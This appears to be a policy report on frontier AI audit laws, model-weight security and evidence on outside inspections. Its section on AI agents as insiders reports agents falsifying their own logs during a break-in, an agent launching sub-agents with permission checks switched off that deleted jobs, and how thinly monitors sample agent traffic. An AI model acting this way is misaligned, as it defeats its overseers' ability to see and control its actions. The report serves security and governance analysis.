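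The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty in Illinois. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

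The outside checks in the Code are evaluations of models, so they wouldn't reveal who can copy the weights. The Code leaves checking this to the company's own assurance arrangements, which may include internal or external audits. Illinois's outside check is therefore broader, although Europe's fines are larger.

### The White House accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary agreements to legislation. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to let the government evaluate their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

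On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump published it as an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, give the staff who oversee their models enough authority, bring in independent assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments.

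The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House then published.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

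As of 6 December, none of these deadlines has passed. The companies can meet the external audit deadline by signing a contract, because there is no date by which an auditor must finish. The deadlines also do not specify what auditors may see or who may read their findings.

The auditor may not do what most people would call an audit. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the internal team and the auditor are both there "to monitor model safety". The auditor could do that by testing each new model without ever looking at access records or how the company makes decisions. Similarly, the new monitoring team won't be an internal audit team unless it is independent of management.

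The accord's controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which would cover one of the main failures of 2026, the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. None of the accord's deadlines mentions protecting model weights.

A company faces no penalty for breaking its promise to the White House, but it might face one for falsely claiming to have kept it. From January 2027, Illinois will prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General could plausibly sue a large developer that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls.

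### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require the largest AI companies to get independent audits. It has sponsors from both parties. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had not previously backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work.

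The bill looks unlikely to pass. Duball writes that Congress was at an impasse at the end of September and that the president still opposed legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

If a federal audit law passes, developers may not need two audits. Illinois will let them follow the federal rules instead if the requirements for independent audits and incident reports are at least roughly as strict as its own. The White House accord wouldn't qualify because it requires nothing.

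| Instrument | Main duty | Who checks | What becomes public | Sanction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance with the law and the developer's framework | A third party that the developer chooses and pays | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | No required auditor | Framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
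| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No required auditor | Framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluate and reduce large-scale risks; secure the weights; report incidents | Independent evaluators of models, with exceptions; the AI Office | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
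| White House accord | Hire an auditor; form a monitoring team; set internal standards | An auditor that the developer chooses | No requirement in the deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits of the largest developers | A third party | None yet | None yet | Bill before Congress in September 2026 |

### The company's own rules or an outside standard?

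In the Illinois audit, the auditor mostly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, rather than whether it meets a standard somebody else wrote. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but largely leaves the company to decide how strict to be about each.

Suppose one developer's framework limits copying of its weights to forty named employees, and an auditor finds that 240 people can copy them. The auditor would have to report a deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. A second developer lets a thousand people copy its weights, but its framework only requires it to restrict access "as appropriate", so an auditor might find that it had complied fully. Members of the public who read both reports could easily conclude that the second developer was safer.

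Penalties make this worse, because the Attorney General can enforce each precise promise, so a company's lawyers will presumably suggest vaguer wording. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law partly remedies this in two ways. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, and a candid auditor could use that part of the report to describe an access list of a thousand people as poor practice. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, so if a good standard for protecting model weights appears, a developer that ignores it will have to publicly explain why.

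An outside standard would apply the same limit to every company, for example on the number of people on an access list, so readers could compare the reports. But somebody has to write the standard, keep it up to date and resist companies that want it weakened. An old standard could also make a company spend money on dangers that are out of date. The EU's Code takes a middle position, requiring certain steps, such as outside evaluation, but letting signatories set much of their own security goal.

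Audits against a company's own framework are still useful. If Anthropic's framework had promised sealed test environments, an auditor would have had a reason to look for the open internet connection and could have recognized the problem without an outside standard. These audits are best at finding where a company is mistaken about itself, but they are least likely to reveal that it has decided not to try very hard.

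### Should governments require audits now?

Supporters of mandatory audits don't trust companies to volunteer for scrutiny that could delay a profitable product. Before he signed the Illinois bill, Pritzker argued that without rules a few companies could "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Events at OpenAI give this view some support. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that executives pushed for faster model testing and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

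A voluntary system also fails to bind the companies that most need it, because a careless developer can refuse to sign, and one that has signed can leave when an audit becomes inconvenient. A legal requirement at least puts the same burden on rivals, so a company doesn't fall behind by being careful.

People who would rather wait before requiring audits by law point out that there are no settled standards for them and perhaps too few people qualified to carry them out. If every large developer had to buy an audit tomorrow, some would get a superficial one, and the public might trust it anyway. Trump told reporters it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine the models because they are so complex. On this view, the accord lets companies and auditors find out what works before it becomes law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord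 in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Opponents of state laws also worry about conflicting rules. Levi and colleagues describe the three states' laws as part of "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard. On audits, the second description is more accurate for now, because only Illinois requires one. A developer that operates there has to publish the report on its website, where people in any state can read it. If more states require audits, their rules could conflict, which is a good argument for a federal law but not for having no law.

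The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical rules, because nobody can yet specify the right tests for a model that doesn't exist, and any tests written into law would soon be out of date. It is much weaker for a basic audit of whether a company follows its own security rules, which experienced auditors can already carry out. Another reason not to wait is that developers will go on training and testing more capable models in the meantime.

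Illinois will require audits, but not until 2028. The delay could help if developers use it for trial audits, which Levi and colleagues suggest they consider before the law requires one. The auditors whom six of the largest companies have promised to hire this month could conduct these trials, if their contracts let them examine the company as well as its models.

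## How does information security keep model weights from leaking, and how good is it today?

Frontier developers protect model weights by limiting who can access them and how fast data can leave the machines that store them. They design these protections mainly to stop criminals and ordinary insiders. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet keep out the most capable states.

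### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a framework from RAND, an American research organisation. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 national security officials. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. They fall into nine groups:

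- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- misusing employees' login details
- breaking the system that checks who may have access
- going round that system, for example to a less protected copy
- exploiting features particular to AI, for example by training an imitation on the model's answers
- intercepting data or reaching networks that are cut off from the internet
- getting physical access to the machines
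- attacking through a supplier
- recruiting, planting or pressuring an employee

A strong defence against one group of attacks does not make up for a weak defence against another. A developer with secure software could still lose its weights to a bribed employee. RAND therefore recommends getting the basic measures right against every group of attacks before investing in advanced ones.

It also divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which describes a system that would probably stop those attackers. Every level includes the measures of the levels below.

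| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Restricted access, an access log, a second login step, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, stronger encryption, hardware login keys, an outside security test |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that don't hand over the file, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme |
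| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from other networks, supervised access for everyone |

RAND based the security levels on expert judgement and did not test them against attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about what would stop state attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A developer that meets SL3 has the measures that experts associate with stopping crime syndicates, but nobody knows how often those measures would work.

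### How the main measures work

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights, because a thief can choose whichever copy is least protected. At SL2, researchers may make copies that nobody tracks centrally, as long as the company searches for any that break its rules. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places.

The company can also give fewer people access. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 20 people to make copies of the weights. Another 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 may run their own code on them if the output is strictly limited. Some of the experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

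Hardened interfaces reduce that conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them. A researcher can ask the model questions or send it training data and get the results, while the weights file stays where it is. Removing the "copy" button isn't enough, because someone could repeatedly use a tool that looks up any single weight until they had the whole file.

At least two people must approve any full copy of the weights. This defends against one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but only if the second person actually reviews the request. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access must also wait at least 24 hours, which gives other staff time to object.

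Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them while the model runs. The chip creates the decryption key inside a sealed area, never releases it, and runs only code that the company has checked and signed. Even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine should see only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

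Insider-threat programmes deal with the people who still have access. At SL3, the company checks every employee's background, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and teaches staff how to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites American defence research on employees convicted of stealing data. In almost 40% of cases, somebody had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. Apparently nobody had in the other cases, so reporting by colleagues can't be the main defence.

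Finally, the company pays outsiders to attack its systems. At SL3, the attackers get the system's design, its code and an employee's login details so they can imitate an insider. At SL4, a program inside the protected environment also keeps trying to contact the internet. This kind of test would have found the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations, although the evaluation environments did not hold Anthropic's model weights.

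RAND wants these defences to form independent layers, each of which would hold if all the others failed. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independence is easy to lose by accident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a setting that, for eleven months, switched off both Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content on traffic from its data-labelling suppliers and the log of what those filters would have caught.

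Most of the measures help against mistakes as well as theft.

| Measure | Accidental leaks | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Fewer files to expose by mistake | Fewer targets |
| Fewer people with access | Fewer people who can make the mistake | Fewer accounts worth stealing |
| Approval by two people | Helps if the second person checks | Stops one insider or one stolen account |
| Hardened interfaces | Staff can't upload a file they can't copy | Strong unless the interface has a flaw |
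| Limits on outgoing data | Slow a mistaken upload of weights, but not of small files | Slow the thief down |
| Confidential computing | A stray copy stays encrypted | Strong, but weaker against physical attacks |
| Insider-threat programme | Little help, apart from training | Aimed at dishonest or pressured employees |
| Outside attack tests | Can find files left open | Can find routes before a thief does |

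### How much time a data limit buys

Defenders can take advantage of the unusually large file size of a frontier model's weights. If data can only leave the system slowly, a thief needs a long time to copy the weights out, however clever the break-in was.

If the weights file is 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits), a connection that carries 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second would move it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A thief could finish overnight, while most of the staff were asleep. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it would take 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days. RAND's SL4 benchmark suggests that no more than about 5% of the size of the weights should leave in a year. At that rate, the whole file would take about 20 years.

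A thief may not need the whole file of weights. Developers often store each weight as 16 bits, but a copy that uses only 4 bits per weight can still work decently and is a quarter of the size. Part of a model may also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, and RAND advises defenders to assume that this part is no more than a tenth of the file.

| What the thief needs | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 5% of the full file per year |
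|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (1,000 gigabytes) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| A quarter (250 gigabytes) | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 5 years |
| A tenth (100 gigabytes) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 2 years |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this weakness and still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

A thief can also get around a limit on each connection by using many connections at once. A hundred connections at 10 megabits per second carry as much as one at 1 gigabit, so the limit has to cover all outgoing data combined. Researchers' individual allowances add up in the same way. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to take the whole file, but two months to take a tenth of it.

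The developer also has to send answers to its customers. If it sent 10 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, that would be 20 gigabytes a day, and the SL4 allowance of 50 gigabytes a year would run out on the third day. Some of RAND's experts called output limits incredibly useful, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Compression can help defenders because it shrinks text much more than it shrinks weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests putting a very tight limit on the most capable model's output, so that it gives only tiny answers to questions from a weaker model. The weaker model then writes the full reply for the customer.

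A data limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, or a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers. It also can't protect small files. At an average of 40 characters per line, the half a million lines of code that Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026 come to about 20 megabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second.

Nine days of warning is useful only if someone with the authority to cut the connection looks within that time. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the tests continue.

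### A draft standard for stopping states

RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what a developer would have to start building now to reach it. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they and their employers don't necessarily endorse all of it.

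In the draft, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and only the machines that need them. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Researchers do most of their work outside the enclaves, in buildings where nobody may bring a phone or other wireless device.

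Data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the data. This protects against common-cause failure, and auditors could easily check for it.

The draft lists several unsolved problems. Developers often train one model across several sites, and the limits might make it impossible to move the huge amounts of data this requires. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that, for some kinds of training, sites could exchange updates once a day by disk. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The chips aren't ready either, because some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and the makers of commercial AI chips don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

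A network without outside connections can't serve the public. The draft's main use case is a developer whose models do AI research inside the company and are worth more there than as a commercial product.

### Training methods are harder to protect

A competitor who learns how a developer trains its models may not need to steal the weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to argue that stolen methods could save a rival years of work.

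They extend RAND's framework to these methods and count 44 ways to obtain them. A company can lock away weights because they are one large file, but a method exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can accidentally give it away at a conference. The experts they consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker could easily exploit human and organisational weaknesses, so better computer security alone won't solve the problem.

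The main remedy proposed for leaks of methods is compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only the part of a method needed for their own work. The lower security levels mostly require ordinary good practice. At the higher levels, companies might have to restrict researchers' travel and conversations, and protecting methods is likely to reduce productivity more than protecting weights. A company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the equivalent of SL2 for its methods.

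This choice would leave a large gap, because none of the data limits in the table above would affect a very small secret. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, notes that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code, and gives the example of an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents on chip design.

### What developers say about their own security

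Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of how it protects its model weights. In May 2025 it adopted a stricter internal standard called ASL-3 and said it had more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, a rule that computers may run only approved software, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The limits were meant to reveal unusual traffic so that security systems could block it, but they were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult on their own. Anthropic said that setting them up had also forced it to find out where its data was going.

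The same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard had to protect against. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) has revised many times, had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company was to apply it.

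By August 2026, Anthropic's published list of main controls had ten entries, including the data limits, physical login keys, and a rule that the most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. The redactions may well be sensible, but they prevent the public from judging how serious the weaknesses in most of the controls are.

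Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and its more capable models are more attractive to steal. Theft also becomes relatively more worthwhile as Anthropic blocks easier ways of misusing or imitating its models. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap now also covers the physical security of data centres, because the company is building its own.

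Other developers' frameworks from 2025 set broadly similar aims, although several companies have since rewritten theirs. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale and recommended roughly SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, with SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. OpenAI called for layered defences and regular outside audits. xAI said its security could stop a motivated thief who didn't work for a state. Meta promised that if a model posed a critical risk, it would let only a small number of experts access the model and would protect it from theft as far as was feasible and commercially practical.

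Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also advertise certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The standard requires a company to identify and manage its risks systematically, but it doesn't specify which attackers the company must be able to stop. A company could therefore hold the certificate at SL2 or at SL4.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind. Some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids. Her estimate is now a year and a half old, and she based it on informal contact with the companies rather than an inspection. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she has a reason to emphasise how far companies fall short, though she has seen more of them than most outsiders.

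Her estimate is broadly consistent with the claims of Anthropic and xAI, which both say they are protected against attackers who don't work for states. But no outsider is known to have tested these claims by trying to take the weights and publishing the result. The public also can't see how many people at each company can copy a model, how many copies exist, or how low the data limits are.

### What security costs

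Better security slows researchers down. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their internals need full access to the weights, so researchers could not use them in their present form under RAND's SL3 benchmark. At SL4, the security team can veto even commercially important decisions, and the company accepts delays as normal.

Thiergart thinks the methods governments use to protect their own secrets would not suit AI developers. Official security clearances take too long, and many of the best engineers are not American citizens. Strict compartmentalisation would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and few researchers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

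Anthropic has begun to test how much working on isolated networks reduces productivity. In May 2026 it was sceptical that it could move its work to such networks within one or two years, and it postponed research on them to concentrate on more basic security. By October it had built a prototype and run some of its work there to measure the loss, but it published no figure. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype did not include matching physical security, so it doesn't show how much the full SL5 design would reduce productivity.

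A developer that accepts these delays on its own may fall behind one that doesn't. Thiergart suggests governments could compensate developers for better security, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

### Is it worth trying to stop a state?

Some experts think a determined state will always get in. States have stolen secrets from intelligence agencies, which have far more security experience than any AI developer. They can recruit a developer's staff, tamper with equipment before it arrives, and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. On this view, SL5 would greatly slow a developer down and still fail, and a half-finished version could be worse because managers would trust it.

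The usual reply is that security can help without being perfect. Thiergart says that developers can at least make attacks "a lot more expensive". A state has a limited number of skilled people, and if one theft occupies most of them for two years, they can't do much else. Delay also helps because downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, so weights that take two years to steal may be worth little by then.

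RAND's analysis weakens the argument about cost in one respect. A state that already owns a collection of unknown software flaws can reuse one at very little cost, so fixing ordinary weaknesses may hardly raise its costs. Data limits, isolation and a very short list of people with access should raise them more, because they force the state to plan a new operation for one particular company.

The risk of theft also depends on how many times an attacker tries. In a hypothetical example, a state that makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If better security cuts the chance per attempt to 1%, the total falls to about 10%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an attacker learns from each one. Still, a developer can greatly reduce the chance of losing its weights without reaching SL5 or stopping every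 attempt.

The argument against trying to secure model weights is therefore strongest for the most demanding measures, if they would nearly halt research and states could still get around them. It is not a reason to skip basic precautions such as keeping weights off laptops.

### AI agents as insiders

RAND's framework was written mainly with human intruders in mind, but developers now also give AI agents access to their systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes heavy use of its most capable models, including one it doesn't plan to release, for its own coding and data work. An agent may misuse its access because an outsider has tricked it, because it is pursuing a goal nobody intended, or because it takes an instruction too far.

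Many safeguards against human insiders don't work on AI agents. A company can't run a background check on an agent or deter it with the threat of prison. Limiting the number of authorised people also helps less, because one authorised researcher can start a hundred agents. Requiring two people to approve a request gives little protection if both use the same model to check it, since one mistake by the model could mislead both.

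Limits on outgoing data, isolated networks and confidential computing work much better, because they don't depend on who or what is trying to take the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states largely overlap with those against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, but their draft has no measures specifically for such a model.

Logs need extra protection too, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records during the attack on Hugging Face. At SL4, monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate machine, where nobody on the monitored network can edit them. That would stop an agent from changing an old record, but not from sending a false one.

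Monitoring is also incomplete. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors covered some internal traffic fully but checked only 0.2% of one large category. If an agent made 100 requests in that category and the monitor sampled them independently, the chance of checking at least one would be about 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). The monitor would then have to detect the problem from that one request. Staff reviewed about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand.

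An incident at Anthropic shows how an agent can escape notice. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and an agent that had quietly copied something would have left no such obvious sign. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

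Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. An outside tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the existing monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

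Thiergart expects that no containment could permanently hold a system far more intelligent than people. She argues for strong containment anyway, because it would give people time to find a better solution.

AI also helps attackers outside the company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources, and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In 2024, RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do at the time. If criminals can now use AI to find software flaws that only states could find then, a developer that hasn't improved its defences since 2024 may no longer be able to stop them, even if it has every measure on the SL3 list.

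## Do outside audits and inspections reduce accidents in other industries?

Outside checks can reduce injuries and pollution, though usually by modest amounts. Most of the strong evidence is about government inspectors, who arrive unannounced and can fine the company. Good evidence is much scarcer for private auditors whom the company chooses and pays.

To measure the effect of an audit or inspection, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to choose at random who gets checked, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance.

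### Surprise inspections and workplace injuries

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones. The inspected businesses later had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their costs for compensating injured workers were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

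Levine (2012) told Congress that the study used insurance claims instead of employers' own injury records because inspectors often tell employers to keep better records. An inspection can therefore increase the number of recorded injuries even if the workplace gets safer. Injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

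Inspections did not noticeably harm the businesses. Of those inspected, 4.4% had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful fall, since it was consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

Despite its title, the study was not quite a randomised trial. The Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, points out that the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names. They couldn't tell which businesses were on it but not drawn, so for comparison they picked uninspected businesses in the same industry and region. The department rated the evidence "moderate". Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the result fairly believable, but hidden differences between the groups could explain part of it.

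The same researchers later studied a federal programme that properly randomised inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, each local office estimated how many it could inspect, and software chose that number at random. Inspectors then arrived without warning. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, gives the main result for 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over about four years. The researchers had published their plan for this analysis in advance, so they could not choose the most favourable of several results. But if inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below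 5%.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate, that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Much of the difference arises because the 3% is the effect of being chosen for inspection, while the 9% is the effect of being inspected. After four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the rest, according to the paper's appendix. If that gap of 50 percentage points reduced injuries by 3%, a single inspection would reduce them by roughly 6% (3% ÷ 0.5). The longer period and other choices in the analysis presumably account for the rest of the difference.

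Employers reported these injuries themselves, so inspected employers might have started hiding some. The researchers limited this problem by counting only serious injuries, which are harder to hide. They also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used another feature of the same programme. OSHA put workplaces with injury rates just above a cutoff on its main list and left off those just below it. The two groups were nearly identical, so which workplaces made the list was close to random. Being just above the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 23 percentage points. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries a year per 100 full-time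 workers, or about 20%.

This is the most favourable estimate and one of the less certain. It applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and when Li and Singleton used data from 2007 alone, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. They add that most earlier studies of OSHA inspections found little or no effect. A reduction of between 3% and 10% seems the safest reading of this work.

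### What happens when the factory no longer pays its auditor?

A private auditor who wants to be hired again needs the company's goodwill, unlike an OSHA inspector. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors would become more honest if they no longer depended on the companies they audited.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, nobody could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Factories paid about 24,000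 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, starting in 2009. They left 240 factories under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace that auditor.
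2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured the pollution again, without warning, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

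Re-checking only a fifth of the work can strongly deter auditors from falsifying reports. If an auditor falsifies reports on ten factories and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that the engineers will visit at least one is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Towards the end of the experiment, engineers also re-checked a sample of factories audited under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the honesty of the two sets of auditors. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

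Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The reform cut this by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors signing up for the experiment can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution in both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

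This pattern probably arose because honest reports reduced pollution where factories had reason to fear the regulator's response. When the regulator found a factory slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power and water less than 10% of the time. For factories at more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

The evidence that auditors became more honest is very strong, but the evidence that pollution fell is weaker because the average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They also introduced the changes together, so they can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. However, the experiment had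 no group with only the other three changes for comparison. Over a longer period, auditors might also have learned to collude with the people who re-checked their work.

The experiment measured pollution rather than accidents, and engineers can measure pollution again a week later. Still, it is the best direct test of the problem that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Illinois will let AI developers do. Gujarat's older safeguards, including auditor certification and rotation, had not prevented widespread false reporting.

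### Why a good safety record can mislead

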